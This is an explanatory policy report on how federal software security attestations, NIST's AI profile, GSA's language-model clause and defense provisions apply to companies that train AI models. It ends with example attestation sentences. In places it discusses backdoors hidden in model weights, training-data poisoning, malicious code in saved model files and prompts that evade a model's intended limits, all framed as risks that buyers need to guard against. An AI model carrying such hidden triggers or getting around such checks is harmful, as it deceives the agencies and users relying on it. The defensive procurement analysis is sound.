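# Secure Development Attestations for AI Model Developers

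## What a secure development attestation is, and what a trained model adds

A secure development attestation is a signed statement by a software supplier that it follows named security practices when it builds its products. Buyers of commercial software rarely see the source code or the supplier's development systems, so they rely on a statement signed by a responsible officer. The best-known example in the United States is the Secure Software Development Attestation Form, usually called the Common Form, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released in March 2024. Federal agencies had to obtain such statements from their software suppliers until January 2026, when the director of the White House budget office withdrew the mandate in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) but let agencies keep using the form.

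The form suits a product that programmers write. A company that trains an AI model also writes code, but most of what it delivers is a very large file of numbers produced by training rather than written by programmers. The company's officer could easily attest to some of the form's statements. Others would be true of the company's code, but a buyer would learn almost nothing about the model from them.

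### Where the form came from

The requirement grew out of the SolarWinds hack, discovered in December 2020. Intruders inserted malware into the company's IT management software while it was being built, and customers, including federal agencies, installed it as a routine update. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify practices that would make the software supply chain safer.

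In *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance Under Executive Order (EO) 14028 Section 4e* (2022), NIST advised agencies to accept a first-party attestation, which means trusting the supplier's own statement, unless the risk called for a check by the buyer or a third party. NIST chose this partly because of concerns about cost and suppliers' intellectual property, according to Washington Technology's *NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive Order* (2022).

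Seven months later, Young (2022) made the advice a rule in *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*. Agencies could use outside software only if its producer attested to following NIST's practices. They could also ask for supporting records, or require a third-party assessment for critical products. Young gave CISA 120 days to write a standard form, but it took eighteen months and two public drafts. CISA released the final version, *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024), on 11 March 2024. The form is cleared under federal paperwork law until 31 March 2027, according to *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024), the edition used by GSA, the government's central purchasing agency.

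The practices themselves come from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, or SSDF. Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson (2022), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, drew them from existing industry and government guidance and described outcomes, leaving each company to choose its own tools and methods. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page sorts the practices into four groups:

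- preparing the organization, which covers people, processes and technology
- protecting the software from tampering and unauthorized access
- producing software with few vulnerabilities
- responding to the vulnerabilities that remain after release

Each practice consists of tasks, which are single actions such as separating and protecting each development environment. NIST expects a company to choose from the SSDF according to risk, cost and feasibility, not to treat it as a checklist. The Common Form turns some of the SSDF's contents into fixed commitments, and an appendix maps each commitment to the corresponding SSDF tasks.

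NIST is revising the SSDF. Its December 2025 draft, *SSDF Version 1.2*, adds two practices, one on continuous improvement and one on reliable software updates, neither of them specific to AI. NIST planned to finish by the end of March 2026, but its framework page, updated that April, still listed version 1.1 as final.

### What the signer commits to

CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) requires the software producer's chief executive, or a designated employee with authority to bind the company, to sign the form. The form covers software developed after 14 September 2022, older software that has had a major version change since then, and software that the producer changes continuously, as with most online services. It excludes software that agencies write themselves, software that anyone can get free of charge, and third-party components inside the product.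 A note above the signature block limits the attestation to "code developed by the producer".

The officer attests, "to the best of my knowledge", that the company "presently makes consistent use" of practices under four headings:

1. Secure environments. The company separates and protects the environments where it develops and builds the software, logs and audits access to them, enforces multi-factor authentication, keeps risky software products out of them as far as it reasonably can, encrypts sensitive data such as credentials, and monitors for incidents and responds to them.
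2. Trusted source code supply chains. The company makes a good-faith effort, with automated tools or comparable processes, to address the security of its own code and of third-party components.
3. Provenance. The company keeps a record of where its internal code and third-party components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible".
4. Vulnerability checks and disclosure. The company checks for vulnerabilities continually and before each release, has a policy for dealing with what it finds, and runs a program through which outsiders can report flaws.

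The officer also promises that the company will tell any agency holding the form if it stops following these practices. Until the company gives that notice, the attestation also covers later versions of the same product. A supplier that cannot attest to everything may list the gaps, describe what it does to offset them and submit a plan for closing them. It may also attach a report from an approved outside assessor, in which case nobody at the company has to sign. CISA estimates that each response takes three hours and twenty minutes, which suggests that it expected suppliers to report what they already do rather than commission a new audit.

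Some of the form's qualifying language was added after the November 2023 draft, so an official who works from the draft would hold suppliers to a stricter promise than the one they signed. The draft required the signature of the chief executive or chief operating officer, and it required the supplier to notify "all impacted agencies" of a lapse. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, objected that a vendor may not know which agencies use its product, since one agency can use it to provide services to another. CISA accordingly limited the duty to agencies that had received the form from the supplier. It also let a designee sign. The final text also added the words "to the greatest extent feasible", according to JD Supra's *CISA Opens Repository for Submission of Software Security Attestation Forms*.

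### How a model is made

Making a model starts with data. For a language model, the developer collects, filters and cleans very large amounts of text from web pages, books, computer code and licensed collections. Engineers then write the architecture, which is ordinary source code that sets how many adjustable numbers, called weights, the model will contain and how they combine to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random, so the model at first produces gibberish.

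Pretraining sets the values of the weights. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across the whole collection of text, which for a large model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

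In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as example answers or people's ratings of competing replies. Often a second model, called a reward model, scores the outputs, and training adjusts the weights to raise those scores. The developer then evaluates what the model can do, how often it makes mistakes, and how it responds to attempts at misuse. If the results are bad, the team goes back to fine-tuning or to the data. At release, the developer either runs the model on its own servers and sells access, or distributes the weights.

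*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), NIST's adaptation of the SSDF to AI, treats model development as everything from data sourcing to evaluation, as well as building the model into other software. It describes this work as "still much more of an art than an exact science".

### Where the form stops fitting

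A reviewer who doubts a supplier's claims about ordinary software can read the source code and rebuild the product. People wrote the code for a reason, so another programmer can read it and ask what each part is for. If someone has added a secret login, the source contains the lines that create it, although a skilled attacker will disguise them. If the supplier has set up its build process to allow it, compiling the same source with the same tools produces a file identical to the one on sale. A match is good evidence that nothing was added between the source code and the product.

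Neither check works on weights. A large model has billions of weights or more, and no single number corresponds to a rule or an intention that a reviewer could look up. A backdoor, meaning behavior that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, would be stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned. Rebuilding fails because a second training run costs about as much as the first, outsiders seldom have the data, and small differences in the order in which chips do arithmetic usually lead to different weights from the same inputs.

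Booth and colleagues write that the usual methods of tracking versions and reproducing results work for the code that defines a model's architecture. The weights, however, take their final form only after training and fine-tuning, and "this is where limitations in tracking all aspects of collection, processing, and training arise". Booth and colleagues advise applying secure practices fully where possible and as far as practical elsewhere, and documenting the parts that the practices do not cover. The Common Form has a procedure for practices that a supplier does not follow. It has no box for parts of the product that the practices do not cover, though a supplier could describe them in an attachment.

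Of the four commitments, the one on secure environments carries over best to model development, because a training cluster needs separation, access logs and multi-factor authentication as much as a build server does. The commitment on source code supply chains covers the training scripts and the libraries they use, but not the training data, which affects the model's behavior far more than the scripts do. Booth and colleagues describe this as a blurring of the boundary between code and data. The provenance commitment has the same gap, because the form applies it to "internal code and third-party components", and it is debatable whether a collection of scraped web pages counts as a component.

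The vulnerability commitment probably fits trained models worst. Automated scanners look for known kinds of flaw in code. A developer can scan every file it owns, find nothing and truthfully sign, even though a cleverly worded request still gets the model to produce output the developer meant to prevent. A programmer can often fix a code flaw by correcting the faulty lines and shipping an update, but a model developer may have to train the model again and then retest it, because the new training can change behavior unrelated to the fault.

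Applying the form to a model also takes some interpretation. Young defined software to include firmware, operating systems, applications, cloud services and products that contain software. On a plain reading, that definition covers a model an agency uses through an online service, because the service is software. A file of weights alone is harder to place, and weights are not "code developed by the producer" in any ordinary sense. A developer could also replace the weights behind a service, keep the product's name, and leave the old attestation in place as long as the developer's practices had not changed. The attestation would still be accurate, but the buyer would be wrong to read it as a statement about the new model.

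### Practice, artifact and behavior claims

A developer's attestation for a model can contain three kinds of claim, which differ in what it takes to check them.

A practice claim is a statement about what the developer does, such as "we log all access to the weights". An auditor can test the claim against records and interviews, but it can be true even if the developer's model is bad.

An artifact claim is a statement about a particular file or record, such as "this file has this hash". A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Anyone who has the file can recompute the hash, so accepting this claim requires very little trust in the developer. But a buyer can't use the hash to judge whether the file is any good.

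A behavior claim is a statement about what the model will or will not do, such as "the model will not help a user write malware". One bad answer refutes it, but testing can't fully confirm it, because testers can try only a tiny share of the inputs users might send. The statement "we ran this test in May" is a practice claim, even though the test was about behavior.

The Common Form consists almost entirely of practice claims. That is a tolerable basis for trusting conventional software, since a doubtful buyer can in principle ask for the code and have someone read it. A buyer of a model can check much less, and will be tempted to read a practice claim as a behavior claim.

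### Signatures, signed records and hardware reports

Executive Order 14028 used the terms "attestation", "conformity" and "artifacts" without defining them, so NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance* had to supply definitions from existing standards. On the Common Form, an attestation is the signature of a named officer, which commits the company to a statement. A willful falsehood can lead to criminal liability.

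Engineers also use "attestation" for records that software produces. A build system or data pipeline can record its input and output files, with their hashes, and sign the record with a cryptographic key. Booth and colleagues use the word this way when they give "attestations of the integrity and provenance of training datasets" as examples of artifacts that development tools can generate. "Signed record" is a clearer name. The signature shows that someone with the key produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but if the pipeline took in a mislabeled dataset, the record will repeat the wrong label.

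Hardware attestation is narrower still. RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet engineering document, describes an exchange in which a device produces evidence about its own state, a verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and a third party uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. For example, a healthcare system might refuse to send patient records to a machine that fails the check. A suitably equipped server could similarly report which software it has loaded and, if its operator has configured it to, which weights file.

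Signed records and hardware attestations can support an artifact claim, often better than an officer could, since executives rarely compute hashes themselves, but neither commits a person to anything. If a developer says that it screened its training data or restricted access to its weights, a machine can supply some of the evidence, but someone at the company still has to sign the statement.

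## Choosing the legal instrument

An agency needs a legal basis for requesting a signed attestation. No government-wide rule has required one since January 2026, so the agency has to rely on its own policy or the contract. For most civilian agencies, the best option today is probably to write the Common Form, with an addendum on AI, into the contract. If an agency buys through GSA, the contract will often also include GSA's new clause on large language models. The clause gives the government useful rights after the award, including a right to test the model, but GSA wrote it mainly to protect government data. It is a poor way to find out how a developer trained a model or protected its weights.

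Congress has ordered defense rules that could go further. Voluntary testing and developers' published safety documents can supply evidence and wording for an attestation, but neither requires anyone to sign a statement for a particular buyer.

### The Common Form with an addendum

Vought kept the Common Form available and also let agencies write contract terms that entitle them to a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. For cloud platforms, Vought advised agencies to request a list for the environment that runs the service. A model developer could satisfy that request by listing only its serving software, so an agency that wants to know about training datasets has to ask for them explicitly.

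The memorandum cites SP 800-218 "and associated appendices", a 2025 CISA draft on the minimum contents of a software bill of materials, and a 2023 CISA framework for listing hardware components. It does not list the AI profile, SP 800-218A, which NIST had published eighteen months earlier as a separate document, so "associated appendices" does not clearly cover it. The omission has little legal effect. Vought offered the list as "additional information and options" and told agencies to match their assurance policies to their own risks and missions. An agency can therefore adopt the AI profile on its own authority, although it can't cite a recommendation from the budget office to persuade a reluctant developer.

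This route is attractive mainly because established federal suppliers already know the form. The form also specifies who signs and what happens when a practice lapses. An addendum can cover training data, weights and evaluation. It should expressly include weights, since the form covers only the producer's code.

Federal paperwork law generally requires an agency to get clearance from the budget office before it asks ten or more companies the same questions in a year. The Common Form's clearance covers only the questions on the form, so an addendum for every model supplier would probably need its own clearance, but a request to a single developer would not.

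The agency should also put the addendum into the solicitation or the contract. If a supplier fills in a form when no contract term requires it, the agency has little leverage if the supplier later declines to update it.

### Whether OMB's objection holds for model developers

Vought justified the withdrawal by arguing that the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also called its procedures unproven and burdensome, and said the policy diverted agencies from writing their own requirements and neglected insecure hardware. The memorandum is less than two pages long and does not support this argument with figures on cost or on the security work that companies gave up.

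The complaint about burden is weak for suppliers that train large models. Even if gathering the evidence took a hundred times as long as CISA's estimate of a little over three hours, it would take one person about two months, a trivial expense compared with the cost of a large training run. The complaint is stronger for a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model, because it may have no compliance staff and may not know the answers.

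The complaint about compliance is much stronger, at least against the current form. A developer could sign the unmodified Common Form without changing its practices, and the official who files it may then stop asking about the weights or the training data. An AI addendum reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since a developer can still describe only what it already does. Even then there is some benefit, because whoever prepares the statement for the officer has to check whether, for example, every copy of the weights is behind access controls, and may find one that isn't. It is hard to say how often that happens.

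Vought's other two complaints support an AI addendum. He objected to uniform requirements like the unmodified form, which an addendum would tailor to models. His other complaint concerned hardware, and anyone who controls the servers that train or run a model may be able to copy or alter its weights. The Common Form has no commitment on chips and servers. An addendum could add one, drawing on the CISA hardware framework that Vought listed.

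The case for one common form is mainly that it avoids duplication. The law firm Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* points out that contractors can no longer rely on a single federal framework and must now follow each agency's requirements separately. The case seems stronger for models than for most software, because a developer's answers about how it trained a given base model, where the data came from and who could copy the weights are the same whichever agency is buying. If twenty agencies each wrote their own questions, the developer would produce twenty slightly different accounts of the same events, and its lawyers would have to reconcile them.

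Agencies differ in what data they give the model, what they let it do without human approval, and how much harm a wrong answer would cause. A sensible approach would be to use common wording for the facts about training and separate questions for each deployment. Vought's memorandum does not prevent agencies from agreeing on common wording among themselves.

### GSA's clause on large language models

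GSA published drafts of its clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on 6 March and 17 June 2026, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). It issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its acquisition rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers could use the clause at once, had to use it in new contracts from 19 October, and may add it to existing ones. GSA also planned to add the clause in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of pre-negotiated contracts that other agencies order from. An agency that buys entirely outside GSA's contracts would have to copy the terms into its own.

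The clause applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. Chatbots, agents and AI-enabled document tools count. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause is automatically removed from a contract if the contractor uses the model only internally, or if the government neither needs nor uses the product's language-model features and those features process no government data. The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including a developer's click-through terms.

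Several of the contractor's duties run to deadlines:

- The contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause.
- It must give notice within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that makes outputs materially more biased, weakens guardrails or behavioral constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness.
- Before it replaces or discontinues a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the old and new models side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
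- If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available.

The seven-day notice gives the government some protection when a developer replaces the weights behind a service that is still covered by an old attestation. The contractor has to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what negative effects it found. But the deadline runs from the day the contractor identifies the change, so the notice gives no advance warning (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). A contractor that tests rarely will also identify few changes. An agency could fix that with an addendum in which the developer attests that it runs a stated set of tests on every new version before release.

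The right to test is probably the most valuable part of the clause for a buyer who doubts a developer's statements. The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. It may test the system as its own users receive it, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces. Zava stresses that this differs from a vendor's demonstration on a separate endpoint, which would not show the buyer how the service it uses behaves. An agency can therefore check some behavior itself instead of asking an officer to vouch for it, but it needs its own test cases and people who can interpret the results. If the results are bad, the government may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the performance problems.

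A developer should be careful about attesting to properties whose meaning is unclear. GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", a requirement from a July 2025 executive order, but contractors must still supply related documentation and testing methods on request, and the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said in an interview for *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. A developer can truthfully attest that it ran a named test for political slant and got a given score, but no careful officer would attest that a model is free of ideological content when the developer and the government may disagree about what counts.

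GSA accepts attestations from subcontractors as evidence of a contractor's compliance, along with the contract terms the contractor passes down and records of its own vetting. But a subcontractor attests that it meets the clause, and most of the clause is about government data. The clause covers only subcontractors that handle that data, so the company that trained the model may owe the government nothing. Will reported that Nvidia had asked for roughly this result, arguing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That is a reasonable principle for protecting data, but authorship is what matters to an official who wants to know whether someone poisoned the training set.

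The part of the clause that comes closest to a statement about weights is its deletion requirement. When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights and their backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing, and must document the deletion. An agency could have a responsible officer sign that document, with a list of the deleted files and their hashes.

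Industry and civil society groups mostly welcomed the final version, though the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said parts of it could still keep technology companies out of the federal market. Formal rulemaking will bring another round of public comment, so an agency that copies the clause into its own contracts should record which version it used.

### Defense contracts

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, could produce the most demanding instrument. It requires the secretary of defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft. It applies to source code, weights, training methods, development data and evaluation software, so it fits a trained model much better than the Common Form does. The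 most capable systems come first, and the strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's category for intelligence and military systems.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) interprets the section as directing the department to put the framework into its contract rules and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its program for assessing contractors' security. The statute gives the secretary a little more discretion than that. The secretary must build on existing programs, including CMMC, "to the maximum extent feasible", and must amend the defense contract rules "or take other similar action". CMMC would suit an attestation because it already combines security assessments with a yearly affirmation by a senior official. But the secretary could choose another instrument, and must weigh the security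 benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

Congress set no deadline for the framework and required only a progress report by 16 June 2026. CMMC began with the authorization act for fiscal year 2020 and was not final until the autumn of 2025, as Crowell & Moring note, so the framework could also take several years. Section 1513 binds only the secretary, not the developer, until the department has issued the framework and changed its contract rules. A contracting officer should confirm that both have happened before citing the section to a supplier.

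Related provisions in the same act could supply material sooner. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a security policy for its own AI systems. The policy must provide for testing and auditing and address threats such as model tampering, supply chain attacks and serialization attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in a saved model file. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the act also directs the secretary to set up a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, and the National Security Agency to develop guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. That guidance, if published, would be a good source of wording on weight security.

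The summary of the next year's bill, in its early form, lists no amendment to the 2026 security framework in section 1513. The subcommittee text of May 2026 in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for getting AI models onto the department's platforms quickly. Later versions of a defense bill often differ a good deal from the subcommittee's, so the enacted text is the one to check. Any citation to section 1513 also needs the year, because the new bill has a different section 1513, on autonomous weapons and other AI that influences the use of force.

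A defense buyer who wants a signed attestation now is therefore in much the same position as a civilian buyer, and can use the Common Form with an addendum.

### Voluntary testing before release

The executive order of 2 June 2026 on the security of advanced AI instead depends on developers volunteering their models for government testing before release, and it is unclear what they would get in return, according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*.

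The government can learn more about a model's behavior from this kind of testing than from any statement about the developer's practices, but the testing is a weak basis for an attestation. A contracting officer cannot compel a developer to volunteer, the testers may not share their findings with the officer, and the developer may keep training the model after the test. At most, a developer could usefully attest that it gave government testers access to a particular version between two dates and state whether that version is the one on sale. An agency could request this in an addendum with almost no burden on either side.

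### Statements that developers already publish

Large developers already make public statements about security and testing, partly because California and the European Union have pushed them to. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest training runs pass. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and secure unreleased weights against theft or tampering. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework, so the published text already has some legal force.

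The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more detailed on some points. Companies that sign its transparency chapter complete a standard form for each model, with entries on the training process and the type and origin of the data. The safety and security chapter, which covers only the most capable models, commits signatories to specify which kinds of attacker their security measures should withstand. Signing is voluntary. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

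Reusing this material would answer much of the complaint about burden, since the developer has already done the work and its lawyers have already approved the wording. But it has gaps. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as mass casualties or more than a billion dollars in damage, so a developer can comply fully without addressing an agency's everyday concerns, such as whether the model misreads benefit claims. Its security provision covers unreleased model weights, while agencies mostly use models already on the market. Developers may redact their California documents to protect trade secrets and security. Under the EU code, they give much of the detail only to regulators or to companies that build on the model. An agency that wants the completed EU form should make it a contract deliverable, because the developer doesn't have to publish it.

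Developers' published frameworks also need some rewriting before anyone signs them. Developers write them largely as plans, with phrases such as "we aim to", and revise them from time to time. An officer who attests to "our published framework" may therefore be promising nothing definite about the product in the contract. The attestation should identify the framework by title, date and hash, name the model, and state in the past or present tense which of the described measures the company applied to it. It should also state whether those measures protect the government's copy of the model, since the developer may run that copy in a separate government cloud that the public framework does not describe.

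## Turning NIST's generative AI profile into statements someone can sign

CISA's instructions let an agency add an AI addendum to the Common Form but leave its content to the agency. The AI profile is the best federal text to start from, because NIST wrote it for model development and federal suppliers already know the framework it extends. But its items don't name a company, a model or a date, because Booth and colleagues wrote it to help companies plan their security work. The frameworks that developers publish have much the same weakness. Someone has to rewrite most of the profile's items before an officer can sign them.

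### The structure of the profile

The core of the profile is a table of 48 tasks, of which 42 come from SSDF version 1.1 and six are new. The table keeps the SSDF's four groups and their codes: PO (prepare), PS (protect), PW (produce) and RV (respond). PS.1.3, for example, is the third task under the first practice in the PS group.

NIST also gives each task a priority. "High" means the task is critically important to the security of model development compared with other tasks. "Medium" means it directly supports that security, and "low" means it helps but generally matters no more than most other tasks. NIST offers these ratings as a starting point and expects each organization to set its own.

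Most tasks come with items specific to AI, and each item has a letter:

- R marks a recommendation, something the organization should do.
- C marks a consideration, something it should consider doing.
- N marks a note, which is background information.

The code PS.1.1.C1 refers to the first consideration under task PS.1.1. Ten of the 48 tasks have no items of this kind, and for those Booth and colleagues refer readers to the SSDF.

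A developer can satisfy every C item by considering it, even if it then does nothing. A drafter should therefore work mainly from the tasks and the R items, and should either turn a C item into a firm commitment or leave it out. Nobody can attest to an N item, because it includes no action to take.

### What the Common Form leaves out

An appendix to the Common Form matches each of the four commitments to SSDF tasks. It lists 31 different tasks, but none of the six that the profile added. CISA released the form four months before NIST published the profile, so it could hardly have included them. The form may still cover those six tasks in other words.

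| New task | Priority | What the developer does | Nearest match in the Common Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | High | Continuously monitors how software behaves in its development environments | Continuous monitoring, under the commitment on secure environments |
| PS.1.2 | High | Protects training, testing and fine-tuning data from unauthorized access and changes | The same commitment, if the data sits inside a covered environment |
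| PS.1.3 | High | Protects weights and configuration parameters from unauthorized access and changes | Task PS.1.1, if "code" includes weights |
| PW.3.1 | High | Analyzes data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it | None |
| PW.3.2 | Medium | Tracks where data came from and documents which data has no known origin | The provenance commitment, if a dataset counts as a component |
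| PW.3.3 | Medium | Puts adversarial samples, inputs designed to mislead the model, into training and testing data | None |

PO.5.3 adds the least, because a developer that truthfully signs the Common Form already monitors its development environments. It would only have to confirm that those environments include the systems that hold its models and datasets.

The gap on weights is wider than the table shows. PS.1.1 calls for storing code so that only authorized people and tools can access it. The appendix lists it under the commitments on source code supply chains and vulnerability checks, neither of which mentions storage or access. Booth and colleagues extend PS.1.1 to weights, but their profile was published after the form, which does not cite it. A reader can therefore connect the form to weights only by going through the appendix and PS.1.1 to the profile. A developer that kept a copy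 of its weights in poorly guarded storage outside its development environment could probably argue that its signature was still truthful.

The form covers poisoning checks even less. Its appendix includes PW.4.4, on checking components from other suppliers, which arguably covers a purchased dataset but would not cover text the developer scraped from the web. If an agency has room for only two additions to the form, PS.1.3 and PW.3.1 are the best choices because both are high priority and the form has no good substitute for either.

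### Why nobody should sign the profile as a whole

An addendum has to list, by number, the SP 800-218A tasks that the developer performs, and preferably the ones it decided against. A single sentence in which the officer attests that the company follows the profile would be simplest, but nearly worthless. Like the SSDF, the profile is "not a checklist to follow", and Booth and colleagues expect organizations to adapt, customize and omit items. A developer could decide that screening its training data for poisoning was too expensive, skip it, and still truthfully say that it follows the profile.

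The profile covers only cybersecurity risk, which a buyer may not expect from its title. Booth and colleagues name privacy, intellectual property and bias as risks that organizations have to manage by other means. The wording of individual tasks can obscure this limit. PW.3.1, for example, includes analyzing data for bias, although the practice it belongs to concerns data that could harm the model's cybersecurity. If a drafter copies the task word for word, an officer will attest to a bias analysis that the company may have done only lightly. It would be better to delete "bias" from the statement, or to ask for a bias analysis separately and specify what it should cover.

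Most data governance is also out of scope. The profile covers the security of training data, such as who could have altered it, but not whether the developer had the right to use the data or how long the developer keeps personal information. Deployment and operation are out of scope too, so an attestation based on the profile would not cover the servers that run the model for an agency. To cover them, the agency needs other terms, such as those of FedRAMP, the government's program for authorizing cloud services.

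Another difficulty is that the profile describes what to do but not how to do it. The current text has no AI examples of how to carry out each task, though NIST is considering adding them, and the SSDF's own examples are about ordinary software. The draft revision of the framework, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), also leaves each organization to define "sensitive data", "qualified person" and "well-secured". Two developers could sign the same sentence and mean quite different things, so the addendum should define any such term it uses.

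The instruction to document whatever secure practices don't cover makes the profile awkward to use as a form, because a signature on the covered parts would leave the rest unmentioned. It is also one of the most useful instructions in the document. An agency could require the list of uncovered parts as an attachment and read it before the attestation. Tracking everything that goes into training is hard, so a developer that says it has nothing to list for a large model probably hasn't looked very carefully.

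### What the profile offers a drafter

Even so, Booth and colleagues clearly expected people to attest to parts of the profile. They note that several organizations may share responsibility for one model, and suggest that the acquirer make an agreement with the others that divides the work and sets out "how each party will attest to its conformance". NIST took this idea from the SSDF, where a customer makes a similar agreement with its platform providers, but only the providers attest. The profile's wording covers every party. Read literally, it would have an agency attest to its own share of the work, which seems fair if, for example, the agency fine-tunes the model on its own records.

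The task numbers make such an agreement fairly easy to write. The parties can put a company's name beside each of the 48 tasks. The company that trained the model would be responsible for PS.1.3, which covers model weights, and the company that built an application on it would be responsible for PW.5.1, which includes checking user inputs and model outputs. Some tasks would need both names, since both companies should have a way to receive reports of flaws. If a task has no name beside it, the parties have found a gap before signing.

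The profile can also help with evidence. Under task PO.3.3, a developer configures its tools to generate records of its security work as the work happens. An officer can then sign on the basis of those records rather than a colleague's assurance. Under the same task, the draft revision of the SSDF gives the sensible example of assigning someone to create the records that tools can't generate. For a model, those might include the minutes of the meeting where its release was approved.

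### A test for an attestable sentence

A sentence is worth signing, and worth receiving, if it has five things:

- a named actor, meaning the company or unit that did the work
- a named artifact, such as a model version, a dataset, a policy or a system
- a date or a period
- evidence that the company holds and could show to a reviewer
- a possible finding that would make the sentence false

NIST wrote the profile's items as general instructions for any developer, so they lack the first three. A drafter can usually add those in a few minutes. Finding the evidence takes longer, because someone has to confirm that the records exist and cover the right model.

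The most important part is the possible finding that would make the sentence false. If no finding could make it false, as with "Example Corp takes a risk-based approach to model security," the buyer learns nothing from it. If the sentence could easily be false but the developer has no good way to find out, an officer who signs it is guessing. The Common Form's phrase "to the best of my knowledge" then protects the officer without informing the buyer.

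### Five items put to the test

RV.1.3.R1 recommends that developers include AI model vulnerabilities in their policies on disclosing and fixing vulnerabilities. It passes as written, once the drafter fills in the names and the date:

> "As of 1 December 2026, Example Corp's vulnerability disclosure policy, version 4, covers vulnerabilities in the model Example-2."

Anyone who reads the policy can see whether the statement is true. The commitment is modest, since a company can have a good policy and still respond slowly to reports, but a buyer would know exactly what the officer had promised.

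RV.2.2.R2 needs rewriting. It recommends that developers "establish and implement" criteria and processes for withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier version. A reviewer can check that a procedure exists by reading it, but it is unclear what it means to have implemented a procedure that the company has never had to use. A rehearsal would settle the question:

> "Example Corp adopted its model withdrawal procedure, version 3, on 1 June 2026. On 14 September 2026 it used the procedure to replace Example-2 with the previous version in a test environment. Annex B contains the record of the exercise."

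The rewritten version requires more than the original, and some developers will not be able to sign it. Those developers can attest to the first sentence alone, and the agency will then know that nobody has tried the procedure.

The word "all" is the problem in RV.1.1.R1, which recommends logging, monitoring and analyzing all of a model's inputs and outputs. A developer that distributes its weights cannot see what people type into copies on their own machines. Even a developer that runs the model itself may have promised some customers that it won't keep their data, and a federal agency could well be one of them. An honest version states where the logging stops:

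> "From 1 July to 30 November 2026, Example Corp logged all requests to Example-2 on its commercial service, except those from customers with a no-retention agreement, and ran automated misuse checks on the logs."

An agency with a no-retention agreement would learn from this sentence, but not from the original item, that the monitoring does not cover its own use.

PS.1.1.C1 is too easy to satisfy. It advises developers to consider preventing all human access to model weights, so any developer can truthfully sign it after briefly discussing the idea and rejecting it. More detail about that discussion would not help a buyer, who wants to know which people have access. The drafter should replace the item with a statement of who has access to the weights.

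PW.7.2.R1 is the item most likely to cause trouble. It recommends that developers "scan all AI models for malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors, and other security issues" under their own code review policies. A hurried official could easily read a signature on it as a promise that the model contains no backdoor, a promise no developer can truthfully make. The item belongs to a practice on reviewing human-readable code, but a backdoor acquired in training would be in the weights, which nobody can read. Booth and colleagues themselves warn that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly.

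As a statement about what the developer did, the item is true but weak, since the developer's own policy determines what counts as a scan. A drafter can still get something useful from it by naming the tool and what it looks for:

> "On 3 November 2026, Example Corp ran the scanner named in annex C on the weights file of Example-2. The scanner looks for executable code hidden in model files, and it found none. Example Corp did not test for backdoors in the weights and does not attest that there are none."

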